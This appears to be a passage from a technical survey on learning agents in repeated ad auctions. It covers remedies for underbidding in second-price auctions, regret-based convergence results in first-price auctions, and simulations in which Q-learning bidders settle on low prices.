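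The same problem affects every deterministic truthful auction in which the winner makes a profit. In such an auction, a winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, and losers pay nothing. Once the winner bids high enough, every bid the loser could make earns zero.

### Giving the loser something to learn

Aggarwal and colleagues propose that the seller occasionally allocate the item at random. The aim is to make truthful bidding strictly better than any other bid, not just at least as good, whatever the rivals do. This requires a bidder's chance of winning to rise with every increase in its bid, which is impossible if the highest bidder always wins.

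One such auction is the staircase auction. The seller picks one of two bidders by a coin toss, regardless of their bids, and gives that bidder the item with probability equal to its bid. The payments make truthful bidding optimal. One way to run this auction is to draw a random price between 0 and 1 and sell to the chosen bidder at that price if it bid at least that much. A bidder with value $v$ who bids $b$ then has an expected payoff of

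$$\frac{v b}{2} - \frac{b^2}{4}.$$

A bidder earns the most by bidding its value, $b = v$, and any other bid earns $(v-b)^2/4$ less. A bidder with a value of 0.5 earns about 0.063 by bidding 0.5 and 0.047 by bidding 0.25, even if its rival always bids 1.

The seller can run the staircase auction with a small probability $q$ and the ordinary second-price auction otherwise. Truthful bidding is then strictly best, and its advantage over every other bid grows steadily. For a fixed set of possible bids, $q$ can shrink to zero as the number of rounds grows and still leave the agents enough time to learn. The combined auction therefore becomes almost identical to a second-price auction, except that the loser bids its full value. This holds for any number of bidders and for any mean-based no-regret agents, whatever their learning rates.

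The remedy also removes a user's incentive to misreport their value to their own agent, apart from a gain that vanishes as the number of auctions grows. If the user with a value of 0.4 reports 1, their agent still wins nearly every auction, but the rival's agent now learns to bid 0.5, so the user pays about 0.5 for something worth 0.4 to them.

### Why this can beat a reserve price

When bidders are rational, allocating the item at random only loses the seller money. Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that if bidders draw their values independently from the same suitably regular distribution, no auction earns more on average than a second-price auction with the right reserve, or minimum price. With two bidders and values uniform between 0 and 1, the best reserve is 0.5. If both bid truthfully, revenue averages about 0.417 per auction, compared with 0.333 without a reserve.

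Aggarwal and colleagues show that learning agents reduce this revenue, and that the loss does not vanish in long runs. When both values are above the reserve, the loser still bids too low. In the example, if the loser made every bid from zero to its value equally often, revenue would fall from 0.417 to about 0.38. The reserve limits the loss because the price never falls below 0.5, but it gives the loser no reason to bid higher.

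Adding a small chance of random allocation to the auction with a reserve restores truthful bidding, and revenue approaches 0.417, more than any reserve price alone earns. The gain comes only from getting agents to bid their values. A later section covers sellers who extract more by changing the rules to exploit learners.

### What the remedy costs the seller

Aggarwal and colleagues also ask how much revenue the seller loses while the agents learn. They compare its actual revenue over $T$ auctions with what a second-price auction would earn from truthful bidders.

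If the seller has to use the same auction throughout, it faces a trade-off. A small $q$ makes the agents learn slowly, while a large $q$ means that the seller keeps giving up revenue after they have learned. For agents that use multiplicative weights with the usual tuning, the total loss is roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{q} + qT,$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The best choice is $q = T^{-1/4}$, which makes the loss of order $T^{3/4}$. For a million auctions, $q$ is about 3 percent and each term is about 32,000. No single truthful auction can achieve a better rate, even if the high agent is truthful from the start.

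The seller can do better by using only the staircase auction at first and then switching permanently to the second-price auction. The loss is then of order $\sqrt{T}$. The seller has to decide in advance when to switch, because otherwise bidders might change their bids to influence the timing. Even using a different auction in every round could not improve on this rate, because bidders using multiplicative weights need about $\sqrt{T}$ auctions to move far from their initial bids.

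The hidden constants matter a great deal because the bound for a single switch is proportional to the square of the number of price levels. With 100 levels and a million auctions, the bound is about 10 million, more than all the items could be worth. It is this large because neighbouring bids are hard to tell apart. In the staircase auction, a bidder with a value of 0.50 loses only 0.000025 by bidding 0.49.

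But the seller can reduce its loss even if the low agent does not learn to distinguish 0.49 from 0.50. Suppose two Hedge agents with values of 1 and 0.5 and learning rates of 0.002 take part in 100,000 staircase auctions. The low agent's average bid would then be about 0.42. After the switch to a second-price auction, its weights would again stop changing, and the seller would lose about 0.08 per auction instead of 0.23. Even if the seller earned nothing from the first 100,000 auctions, it would lose about 122,000 over a million auctions, compared with 230,000 if it had used the second-price auction from the start.

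These calculations assume that agents learn the expected payoff of every bid they could have made. With partial feedback, the remedy still works for mean-based algorithms, including variants of EXP3, but more slowly. Aggarwal and colleagues do not work out the rates for this case, but if the threshold in the mean-based definition shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, as it does for EXP3, their general formulas give a loss of order $T^{7/8}$ with one fixed auction and $T^{3/4}$ with a planned switch. For a million auctions, these are about 178,000 and 32,000, ignoring constant factors. Their proof that the loser keeps underbidding covers only multiplicative weights with full feedback, so it does not show how far bandit agents would underbid without the remedy.

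## First-price auctions between no-regret bidders

In the second-price auctions of the previous section, the price stays low because the losing agent stops learning. First-price rules make this less likely. The winner pays its own bid, so it has a reason to try lower bids. When it bids below its rival's value, the rival can win at a profit and learns to bid higher. In simulations by Kolumbus and Nisan, two multiplicative-weights agents with values of 1 and 0.5 reached the outcome of a second-price auction with truthful bids, at a price of about 0.5, compared with 0.27 when the same kind of agents learned under second-price rules. But agents can also have no regret while the price stays far lower.

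### Low prices without regret

Kolumbus and Nisan give an example with two bidders who both value the item at 1, so the second-price outcome would be a price of 1. They always bid the same amount, and a coin toss decides who wins. They bid 0 in a quarter of the auctions, 0.46 in another quarter, 0.64 in another and 0.73 in the rest. The seller earns an average of (0 + 0.46 + 0.64 + 0.73)/4, or about 0.46, per auction. Each bidder wins half the auctions at each price and earns an average of (1 + 0.54 + 0.36 + 0.27)/8, or about 0.271.

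To check whether a bidder could do better with one fixed bid, we can test the bids just above each of the rival's four bids, which are the best candidates if bids come in steps of 0.01.

| Fixed bid | Share of auctions won | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1/4 | 0.248 |
| 0.47 | 1/2 | 0.265 |
| 0.65 | 3/4 | 0.263 |
| 0.74 | all | 0.260 |

No fixed bid earns as much as 0.271, so neither bidder has any regret, and the pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium. A low fixed bid loses whenever the rival bids high, and a high one overpays whenever the rival bids 0.

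Swap regret, however, is large. A bidder that added 0.01 to each of its bids would win every auction and earn about 0.53, almost twice as much. Regret against fixed bids does not include this gain because no fixed bid can follow the rival's bids up and down.

Feldman and colleagues work out how bad such equilibria can be. The seller always earns at least $1 - 2/e$, or about 26 percent, of the second-highest value, for any number of bidders. The worst case again has two bidders who value the item at 1, make identical bids and win half the time each. Their common bid is now random, and the probability that it is at most $x$ is

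$$F(x) = \frac{1}{e(1-x)}, \qquad 0 \le x \le 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.63.$$

Both bidders bid zero in about 37 percent of auctions. A bidder that switched to a fixed bid of $x$ would earn $(1-x) \times F(x) = 1/e$, or about 0.368, whatever $x$ it chose in this range. It already earns that much from the coin tosses, so it has no reason to switch. The seller gets the remaining 0.264.

More competition limits how much revenue the seller can lose. If $n$ bidders all value the item at 1, the lowest possible revenue is $1 - n/e^{n-1}$, which is 0.59 for three bidders and 0.91 for five. Revenue must also approach the second-highest value when the highest value is very far above it.

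The item can also go to a bidder who doesn't value it most. If nobody bids above their value, the winner's average value is at least 81 percent of the highest value. The 81 percent worst case occurs with values of 1 and about 0.73, where the bidder with the higher value wins about a third of the auctions. If bidders may bid above their values, the guarantee falls to 63 percent.

### Why mean-based agents leave these equilibria

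Agents would have to coordinate closely to keep up the four-bid pattern. Over all past auctions, always bidding 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 would have earned an average of 0.125, 0.203, 0.225 or 0.236 per auction, respectively. Always bidding 0.47 would have earned 0.265. Its lead in total earnings grows with every auction, so a mean-based agent would eventually abandon all four bids.

Kolumbus and Nisan use this observation to define a narrower kind of equilibrium. They call a coarse correlated equilibrium co-undominated if neither agent uses a bid that is weakly dominated given the bids its rival uses. A bid is weakly dominated if some other bid never earns less against those rival bids and sometimes earns more. In the example, 0.01 weakly dominates 0 because it wins outright when the rival bids 0 and earns the same otherwise.

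They prove that if the long-run frequencies of two mean-based no-regret agents' bid pairs converge, those frequencies form a co-undominated equilibrium. Otherwise, some dominating bid's total payoff would keep growing relative to that of the bid it dominates, and the agent would stop using the dominated bid. The result determines who wins in both first-price and second-price auctions, but it determines the price only in first-price auctions.

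To see why, suppose that the values are 1 and 0.5, bids are in whole cents, and the lowest bid that the high agent still makes is 0.30. There are three possibilities:

- The low agent's lowest bid is also 0.30. The high agent would then do better with 0.31, which turns a coin toss into a certain win.
- The low agent's lowest bid is above 0.30. The high agent's bid of 0.30 then always loses, while 0.51 would always win and earn 0.49.
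- The low agent's lowest bid is below 0.30. That bid always loses, while 0.48 would earn the low agent 0.02 whenever the high agent bids 0.30, and would never lose money.

In each case, one agent is using a dominated bid. The same reasoning rules out every bid below 0.48 by the high agent, which never needs to bid more than 0.51. The proof also shows that the high agent ties or loses in at most about 4 percent of auctions in this case. With finer price steps, this share goes to zero and the price goes to 0.5.

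The theorem does not cover agents whose bid frequencies never settle. Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture that its conclusion holds for multiplicative weights without assuming that the frequencies settle. Their simulations support the conjecture, although agents with equal values approached the second-price outcome extremely slowly.

### Ties for the highest value

In *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2022) prove convergence, but only when at least two bidders share the highest value, $v$. They measure values and bids in whole price steps and assume every bidder bids at least one step below its value.

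| Bidders with value $v$ | Long-run behaviour of mean-based agents |
|---|---|
| Three or more | All of them bid $v-1$ |
| Two | Both bid $v-1$ in almost every auction, or both bid $v-2$ |
| One | They may never reach a Nash equilibrium |

The proof eliminates bids from the lowest up. Suppose two bidders value the item at 4. If one bids 0, the other earns 4/2 = 2 on average by also bidding 0, but 3 by bidding 1, so both learn to stop bidding 0. Then, against a bid of 1, bidding 1 earns 1.5 and bidding 2 earns 2, so they learn to stop bidding 1 as well. When both bid 2, however, each earns 1, and raising the bid to 3 would also earn 1, so two bidders can stop at $v-2$. With three bidders, a three-way tie at 2 earns each only 2/3, so they move up to 3.

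The algorithm and chance determine which of the two prices emerges. Deng and colleagues ran auctions between two agents that each valued the item at 4. The agents usually made the bid with the best record and occasionally tried a random one. Of 1,000 runs, 868 ended at a price of 2 and 132 at 3. When the agents used multiplicative weights instead, all 1,000 runs ended at 3. If bids are in whole cents, the two prices differ by one cent.

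Two bidders can also reach $v-2$ on average without settling there. Deng and colleagues construct a mean-based algorithm that, with some probability, bids $v-2$ in almost all auctions but keeps returning to $v-1$, less and less often. This cannot happen if a third bidder's value is only one step below the highest value, in which case the two leading bidders settle at $v-1$.

When only one bidder has the highest value, the agents' bids can cycle. Deng and colleagues give an example with values of 10, 7 and 7, in which all three agents follow the leader, meaning that each makes the bid that would have earned it the most so far. With a suitable rule for ties, they repeat the bids (7, 6, 1), (7, 1, 6) and (7, 1, 1) forever. The third set of bids is not a Nash equilibrium because the bidder with value 10 could win with 2. That bidder keeps bidding 7 because always bidding 7 earns 3 per auction,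 while always bidding 2 would win only a third of the time and earn 2.67 on average.

This cycle doesn't hurt the seller, since the strongest bidder wins every auction and pays 7. Only the losing bids fail to converge. In a simulation with values of 8 and 6, agents that made occasional random bids also cycled. Apart from those random bids, the high-value agent switched between 5 and 6 and the low-value agent between 3 and 5, so the price stayed within about one step of the second-highest value. With multiplicative weights, the high-value agent seemed to settle at 6, while the low-value agent's bids kept changing. These examples are reassuring about revenue, but they do not prove that it will be high whenever one bidder has the highest value.

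The proof also gives no useful estimate of how quickly bidding settles. It eliminates one bid per stage. With two bidders and values of 100 price steps, there are nearly a hundred stages, and each ends at least 1,600 times later than the one before. In the simulations with values of 4, by contrast, every run had settled within 2,000 auctions.

### Online gradient ascent

A more recent theorem guarantees the second-price outcome however many bidders share the highest value, and without assuming that play converges. Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin (2026), in *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions*, prove it for online gradient ascent, a no-regret algorithm that adds to the probability of each bid instead of multiplying its weight. After each auction, the agent does the following:

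1. Add to each bid's probability the step size times the payoff that bid would have earned.
2. Subtract the same amount from every probability so that they again sum to 1. If this would make some of them negative, set those to zero and adjust the amount.

In the earlier example, a bidder with a value of 1 can bid 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 and faces a competing bid of 0.3, so the payoffs are 0, 0.6 and 0.4. With equal starting probabilities and a step size of 0.5, the new probabilities are 0.17, 0.47 and 0.37. After a second such auction, the probabilities are 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Multiplicative weights would never reduce the probability of bidding 0.2 to exactly zero.

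Online gradient ascent is not mean-based, so the proofs for mean-based agents do not apply to it. Once a bid's probability is zero, further poor results cannot lower it, so the agent does not keep a full record of how badly the bid has done and can quickly return to the bid if its payoffs improve. According to Ahunbay and colleagues, online gradient ascent may even keep using an action that is worse than another whatever the other players do.

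The theorem requires the two bidders with the highest values to use online gradient ascent with step sizes that ensure no regret. The other bidders can bid in any way below their values. On average over time, the seller earns at least the second-highest value minus two price steps, and the winner's value is at least the highest value minus two price steps. If the two highest values are more than two price steps apart, both shortfalls disappear in the long run. With values of 1 and 0.5 and bids in cents, the bidder with value 1 eventually wins almost every auction at 0.50.

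The proof again eliminates the high agent's lowest bids one at a time, but it uses a potential function. This is a function $h$ of the agents' bidding probabilities that tends to rise as they learn. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the high agent makes a certain low bid in auction $t$, and let $\eta$ be the step size. If each update raises $h$ by at least $\eta\,p_t$, apart from an error of order $\eta^2$, then

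$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t \;\le\; \frac{\text{range of } h}{\eta T} + C\eta$$

for some constant $C$. Since $h$ cannot rise beyond its maximum, the agent can make the low bid only so often. With $\eta = 1/\sqrt{T}$, the average probability of that bid falls at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$. The proof then removes the bid, finds a potential for the next-lowest one, and finally combines all the potentials into one.

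The hard part is finding suitable potential functions. A natural choice, a quadratic function that falls as the probability of the low bid rises, doesn't always work. Its rate of change depends on whether the agent would gain by shifting probability from the low bid evenly to all higher bids. Suppose two bidders with values of 1 both bid 0, so each earns 0.5. A bidder who shifted evenly to the bids from 0.01 to 0.99 would win every auction at an average price of 0.5, and so would still earn 0.5. The quadratic potential therefore doesn't rise, as it would need to for the argument to hold.

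With three such bidders, a tie at 0 earns each only 0.33, so the shift is profitable. Earlier proofs for online gradient ascent therefore needed at least three bidders with the highest value. Ahunbay and colleagues add a cubic term that tilts the shift slightly towards the next bid up, which in the example is 0.01 and would earn 0.99. This tilt makes the potential rise even with only two bidders.

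The proof assumes that each agent learns what every bid would earn on average against its rivals' current probabilities, but even minimum-bid feedback reveals only the result against the bids the rivals actually made. The guarantee may also take a very long time to take effect, because the constants in the proof grow exponentially with the second-highest value, measured in price steps. Ahunbay and colleagues suspect that exponential time may be unavoidable in games generally, but think that a better choice of potentials might give a much faster rate for auctions. They leave open whether the method extends to Hedge.

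### Agents without swap regret

Feldman and colleagues give a direct argument that rules out low prices for agents without swap regret. Suppose the values are 1 and 0.5, and the lowest price at which anyone wins is 0.30. At least one of the two agents wins no more than half of the auctions won at this price. If that agent bid 0.31 whenever it now bids 0.30 or less, it would win all of those auctions. It would gain at least 0.19 from each extra win and pay at most 0.01 more for each win it already had, so it has swap regret. The same argument applies to any price more than a few cents below 0.50.

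Over a finite number of auctions, agents still have some swap regret, which weakens the argument. If the item sells at 0.30 in only a few auctions, an agent can miss the gain from bidding 0.31 without accumulating much regret. The item can then sell at 0.31 in a few more auctions, and so on up the price grid. How small must swap regret be for the seller to earn close to the second-highest value?

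Ipsen and Skoulakis answer this by writing the lowest possible revenue as a linear program. The program searches over all joint distributions of bids in which no agent could gain more than $\varepsilon$ per auction by substituting bids. Any solution to a related problem, the dual program, gives a lower limit on revenue, and they construct one explicitly. If bids come in steps of $1/k$, average revenue is at least

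$$v_2 - \frac{3}{k} - C\,\varepsilon k^2,$$

where $v_2$ is the second-highest value and $C$ is a constant. With the best general algorithm for reducing swap regret, the last term falls to order $\delta$ after about $k^5/\delta^2$ auctions, leaving out constants and logarithms. The best bound that they could derive from earlier arguments grew faster than any power of $k$.

For a grid of 100 bids, the $3/k$ term is 0.03. Reducing the last term to about 0.01 takes about $10^{14}$ auctions, or more than 3,000 years at a thousand auctions a second. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about $10^{12}$ auctions, or 32 years at the same rate. After a million auctions, the bound on swap regret is 0.01 per auction. Multiplying this by $k^2$ gives a possible loss of 100, far more than the item is worth, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at that point.

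With a coarser grid, the last term falls faster but the $3/k$ term is larger. With ten price levels, the last term is about 0.1 after ten million auctions, and the $3/k$ term is 0.3. If all the bidders use certain specialized algorithms that learn unusually fast against each other, the number of auctions needed grows like $1/\delta$ instead of $1/\delta^2$.

The true learning time is probably much shorter. In experiments by Ipsen and Skoulakis, revenue rose faster than their theorem suggests, both for persistent values and for values drawn anew in each auction. They also construct a case in which revenue falls short by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, so some loss is unavoidable. This still leaves a wide gap between that loss and one of order $\varepsilon k^2$.

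### Reporting a value to one's own agent

When agents reach the second-price outcome, the agent with the highest reported value wins and pays roughly the second-highest report. Their users are in effect taking part in a second-price auction, so each user does best by reporting their true value to their agent, whatever the other users do.

In the second-price auction, the user with a value of 0.4 gained by reporting a value of 1 against a rival with a value of 0.5. In the first-price auction, the rival's agent keeps competing up to about 0.5, so the same report would win the item at about that price and lose the user about 0.1 each time. A user with the higher value also gains nothing by reporting a lower value, because its agent already pays only what it must to beat the rival.

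Kolumbus and Nisan find that when people bid through learning agents, reporting their true values to those agents is the best choice in first-price auctions but not in second-price auctions, which reverses the usual result. In first-price auctions, any gain from misreporting vanishes as the number of auctions grows and the price steps shrink.

### Two ad slots

This result depends on having only one item. Kolumbus and Nisan also study a first-price version of the two-slot auction from the previous section, in which each of two bidders pays its own bid per click. The lower slot again attracts half as many clicks as the top one. If both bidders value a click at 1, the two slots are worth 1.5 in total.

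The lower slot is also worth something, so a bidder has an alternative to competing for the top one. Against a rival who bids 0.2, a bid of 0.21 wins the top slot and earns 0.79, while a bid of zero takes the lower slot for free and earns 0.5. Outbidding the rival is better until the rival's bid reaches about 0.5. After that, bidding zero is better. In simulations with multiplicative weights, the agents' bids rise together from near zero to about half their value, then fall back and start again, without ever settling.

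In the Nash equilibrium of this auction, the bidders randomize independently and earn 0.5 each, leaving the seller a third of the total value. The learning agents earn slightly more, about 0.52 each, and the seller's share is 31 percent. Because their bids are correlated, the agents spend less than they would if they randomized independently.

Users can gain much more by misreporting. In simulations where one user reports an extremely high value and the other reports 0.54, the low agent bids zero in almost every auction and takes the lower slot for free, which gives its user 0.5. The high agent wins the top slot at an average price of about 1/6, so its user earns about 5/6. The seller gets only that 1/6, or 11 percent of the total value.

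This is an equilibrium between the users. A higher report by the second user would make its agent match the high agent's bids more often, but would also raise the price of each match. A report of 0.54 best balances these two effects. Each user would prefer to be the one reporting a high value, but if both do, both lose money.

Kolumbus and Nisan calculate these figures from formulas they fitted to the simulated bids. They can't explain why agents produce this pattern, but the formulas predict the simulated payoffs closely. Several other learning algorithms gave similar results.

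### Values drawn anew in each auction

The results so far mostly concern values that stay the same from one auction to the next. When bidders instead draw private values from the same distribution before each auction, the natural benchmark is the Bayes–Nash equilibrium, in which each bidder knows its own value but only the distribution of its rivals' values. Each bidder then bids what it expects the highest rival value to be, given that this value is below its own. With two bidders and uniform values, each bids half its own value. Feng and colleagues' mean-based agents learned this strategy after a long phase of random bidding.

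Without such a phase, no-regret agents approach a larger set, the Bayesian coarse correlated equilibria, in which no bidder could gain by switching to one fixed bid for each value. *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (2015) proves this and shows that the resulting total value is reasonably high in such auctions. Whether prices are also high depends on the distribution of values.

*On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (Ahunbay and Bichler, 2024) shows that low prices are possible if high values are more common than low ones. This can happen when bidders with different values pool, meaning they all make the same low bid. Suppose two bidders pool at zero. A bidder with value $v$ wins half the time and earns $v/2$, whereas always winning at its equilibrium bid, $\beta(v)$, would earn it $v - \beta(v)$.

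| Probability of a value below $v$ | Equilibrium bid | Payoff from always winning at that bid | Payoff from pooling at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{v}$ (low values more common) | $v/3$ | $2v/3$ | $v/2$ |
| $v$ (uniform) | $v/2$ | $v/2$ | $v/2$ |
| $v^2$ (high values more common) | $2v/3$ | $v/3$ | $v/2$ |

In the last row, a bidder would do better by pooling than by making the equilibrium bid, even if that bid were certain to win. Bidders who pooled at zero in every auction would still have regret, because a bid of 0.01 would always have won. But they can avoid regret by coordinating on several pooled bids, as in the four-bid example at the start of this section.

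Ahunbay and Bichler prove that the Bayes–Nash equilibrium is the only such outcome if lower values are always strictly more common than higher ones and the bidders use the same smooth strategies, with bids that never fall as values rise. Their calculations for two bidders suggest that the result also holds for uniformly distributed values. The proof does not cover bell-shaped distributions, because below the peak higher values are more common. The result would hold for any distribution if agents always bid strictly more for higher values, but they know of no algorithm that guarantees this.

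Gradient-based agents seem to do better. *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues, 2026) defines a smaller set of equilibria that also accounts for the gradual shifts of probability against which online gradient ascent has no regret. In the paper's calculations, this set often shrinks towards the Bayes–Nash equilibrium as the price grid becomes finer, even for some distributions where ordinary no-regret learning allows low prices. The paper has no general proof that the set always shrinks.

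Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games*, prove that the bids themselves converge, as well as their averages, if all the bidders share one strategy and update it together. Let $b(v)$ be the bid for value $v$. With two bidders and uniform values, each bid changes at the rate

$$-v + \frac{v - b(v)}{b'(v)}.$$

The first term is the cost of paying slightly more when the bidder wins, which happens with probability $v$. The second is the gain from winning more often, which is larger when the slope $b'(v)$ is small, because rivals' bids are then closer together and a small increase beats more of them. The rate is $+2v$ if everyone bids a quarter of their value, so bids rise, and $-2v/3$ if everyone bids three-quarters, so bids fall. It is zero if everyone bids half their value.

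Bids converge to equilibrium from any continuous starting strategy in which they lie between zero and the bidder's value and never fall as the value rises. Bidders with different values can even start with the same bid. The proof shows that the largest gap between any bid and its equilibrium level always shrinks. With two bidders and uniform values, it shrinks like $e^{-t}$, where $t$ is the number of updates times the step size. With $n \ge 3$ bidders, the rate is $t^{-1/(n-2)}$, so ten bidders would need $10^8$ times as long to cut the gap to a tenth. Bidders with low values almost never win against so many rivals, so they learn very little from their payoffs about how to adjust their bids.

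Real advertisers' agents start from different bids, learn at different rates and see different results. Bichler and colleagues leave open whether such independent agents would also converge.

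## Q-learning bidders and low bids in first-price auctions

In the first-price auctions of the previous section, most learning agents ended up bidding close to the second-highest value. Agents that use Q-learning, a well-known reinforcement learning algorithm, can instead keep bidding far below it.

### Q-learning without memory

A Q-learning agent estimates, for each action, how much it will earn in total if it takes that action now and the best available actions from then on. Many versions keep separate estimates for different situations, such as each possible pair of last bids. The simplest version has no memory of past play and keeps one estimate, $Q(b)$, for each bid $b$. After bidding $b_t$ and earning $r_t$, the agent makes a single update:

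$$Q(b_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(b_t) + \alpha\,\big[r_t + \gamma \max_b Q(b)\big].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the new figure in brackets. The discount factor $\gamma$ is how much a payoff in the next auction counts relative to one now. The agent makes the bid with the highest estimate, but with a small probability it picks a bid at random instead.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent with a value of 1 bids 0.20, the bid with the highest estimate, 40. If it wins, it earns 0.80 and the estimate rises to 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × (0.80 + 0.99 × 40) = 40.02. If it loses, the estimate falls to 39.98. One result barely changes the estimate because nearly all of the estimate is expected future payoffs.

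Like EXP3, this agent learns only from the bid it made, but it does not correct for how rarely it makes each bid. It leaves its estimates for all other bids unchanged, even if the competition has changed since it last made them. Q-learning finds the best actions in a stable environment if it tries every action often enough, but it has no such guarantee against other learners. It also does not guarantee no regret.

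### Low revenue in simulated auctions

*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) simulates auctions between two such agents with the parameters above. Both agents value the item at 1 and choose among 19 bids, from 0.05 to 0.95. After each auction they learn only whether they won and what they earned. Their estimates of every bid's value start impossibly high, so they try each bid until its estimate falls to a realistic level. Random bids start at 2.5 percent of auctions and soon become rare, totaling only about 125 per agent in a whole run.

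In a single auction, the equilibrium is for both agents to bid 0.95 in either format, or possibly 0.90 under first-price rules. Over 1,000 runs of a million auctions each, average revenue at the end was 0.95 in second-price auctions but only 0.24 in first-price auctions. The final first-price bids varied widely between runs, but within each run the two agents always ended up bidding the same amount.

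These low bids are not a coarse correlated equilibrium. At a price of 0.24, each agent earns about 0.38 per auction on average. An agent that always bid one step more than its rival would earn about 0.71 while the rival's bid stayed the same.

By contrast, Kolumbus and Nisan's multiplicative-weights agents paid more in first-price auctions than in second-price auctions, partly because the losing agent stopped learning under second-price rules. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's setup with both values at 1 and no bid above 0.95, a losing agent can always gain by bidding more. But when they changed the values to 1 and 0.83, first-price bids still stayed low, while second-price bids clustered around 0.83.

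### The cycle that keeps bids low

Suppose two agents both bid 0.20 in repeated first-price auctions. Each wins half the time and earns an average of 0.40 per auction, so its estimate of the value of bidding 0.20 settles at 0.40/(1 − 0.99) = 40.

1. A occasionally bids 0.25 at random. Each time it wins and earns 0.75, so its estimate for 0.25 rises. If that estimate starts at 39, about 27 tries lift it above 40, and A switches to 0.25.
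2. B now loses every auction with 0.20. After about 50 losses, its estimate for that bid has fallen from 40 to 39, and B starts trying other bids.
3. If B bids less than 0.25, it keeps losing. If it bids more, A starts losing and has to search instead. The search pauses only when both make the same bid, for example 0.25.
4. At 0.25, each agent wins half the time and earns 0.375 on average, so the estimate for 0.25 drifts down towards 37.5. A has hardly bid 0.20 since step 1, so its estimate for that bid is still close to 40. Once the estimate for 0.25 falls below this, A goes back to 0.20. If B does the same at about the same time, the low price returns.

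The agents may try several bids before they return. In one simulation in which exploration never stopped, they bid 0.20 for a long time, searched for a while and then settled temporarily on 0.30.

Second-price auctions remove the incentive to lower a bid after a rival does. Suppose two agents both bid 0.60 and one drops back to 0.20. In a first-price auction, the other agent wins but still pays 0.60, so it gains by lowering its bid to 0.25. In a second-price auction, it pays only 0.20 without changing its bid.

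The agents don't settle on 0.05, which would earn them the most, because it looks bad from the start. While both are still trying every bid, it wins only about 5 percent of the time. Banchio and Skrzypacz checked this by adding several negative bids, which never win. A bid of 0.05 then won almost 30 percent of the early auctions, and the agents settled on the lowest positive bids more often.

The same mechanism makes a reserve price less effective. With a reserve of 0.2, lower bids never win, so the bidders can more easily coordinate on a bid just above the reserve. The final bids looked like the original distribution cut off at 0.2, without a general shift upwards.

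### Tests of other explanations

Second-price auctions, unlike first-price auctions, have a bid that is best whatever the rival does. To test whether this explains the gap between the two formats, Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated auctions in which the winner pays a weighted average of the two bids. If the winner's own bid has any weight, truthful bidding is no longer always best. Yet the agents still bid competitively when that weight was small, and low prices became more common only gradually as it grew.

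Another possibility is that profitable bids are harder to find by chance under first-price rules. If both agents bid 0.35, switching to any higher bid is profitable in a second-price auction, but in a first-price auction a bid above about 0.65 earns less than staying at 0.35. Restricting agents to experimenting with the two bids next to their current one removed this difference, since one of the two is profitable in each format, but hardly changed the results.

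When both agents started at 0.40 and explored enough, the second-price auction returned to competitive bidding while the first-price auction stayed low. This is evidence against the possibility that second-price bidders would also stay at low bids if they reached them.

The agents might also get stuck because they stop exploring. To test this, Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 100 million auctions in which the agents kept making one bid in a thousand at random. The second-price agents mostly bid 0.95, while the first-price agents moved among low bids.

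To test their explanation, they made agents sometimes choose the lowest bid whose estimated value was close to the highest. Prices then often fell below equilibrium in second-price auctions too. This shows, unsurprisingly, that a bias towards lower bids is enough to produce low prices. The evidence that this bias operates in ordinary first-price auctions comes less from this test than from the recorded estimates and the failure of the other explanations.

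### When bidders learn the highest competing bid

Banchio and Skrzypacz then gave the agents the highest competing bid after every auction, as Google does with its minimum bid to win. The agents used it to calculate what each possible bid would have earned and updated their estimate for that bid. In 500 runs, first-price bids rose to nearly the competitive level.

Suppose both agents have moved from 0.30 to 0.35. With win/loss feedback, each agent's estimate for 0.30 is still the higher one, so it tends to return to that bid. With the new information, each agent can calculate that 0.30 would have earned nothing against 0.35, and it lowers its estimate for 0.30. A bid of 0.40 would have earned 0.60, compared with an average of 0.325 from sharing wins at 0.35. The agents therefore move up to 0.40, then to 0.45, and so on. Sometimes both experiment with low bids at once and the price falls,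 but it soon climbs back.

The update also makes the discount factor irrelevant to the choice of bid. Every estimate now receives the same future term, $\gamma \max_b Q(b)$, in every auction, so the term cancels when the agent compares two bids. The agent therefore compares bids by the average of what each would have earned, with most of the weight on the last few dozen auctions. Its estimate for 0.30 no longer includes the good results from when the rival was also bidding 0.30.

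In these simulations, disclosure raises losers' bids far more than it lowers winners' bids, and the seller gains a great deal. But the seller gains only if the agents would otherwise bid low and if they use the information in this way. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that disclosure could backfire if agents instead remembered their rivals' bids and based their own on them, because they might then learn to take turns winning.

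### Does the result depend on the algorithm?

In *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, Bichler and colleagues reproduced the low first-price bids and then varied the agents. They ran each pairing 100 times for 500,000 auctions. In the original version, all estimates start at 100.

| Agents | First-price bids |
|---|---|
| Two original Q-learners | far below equilibrium |
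| The same, with a discount factor of 0.25 | closer to equilibrium |
| The same, with 2.5 percent random bids throughout | cycle, often returning to low levels |
| Two Q-learners with 2.5 percent random bids and estimates that start at zero | reach equilibrium |
| Q-learner against EXP3 | reach equilibrium, but slowly |
| Two EXP3 agents | reach equilibrium quickly |

The last row fits the theorem by Deng and colleagues from the previous section, which predicts bids of 0.90 or 0.95 here. EXP3 agents reach these bids with win/loss feedback alone, so disclosure would add little revenue.

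Most other combinations of bandit algorithms that Bichler and colleagues tried also reached equilibrium, though a few pairings with Q-learners did not. They conclude that low bids are the exception. That is a fair reading of their simulations, but one exception is Q-learning with high starting estimates and patient agents, which is a standard setup.

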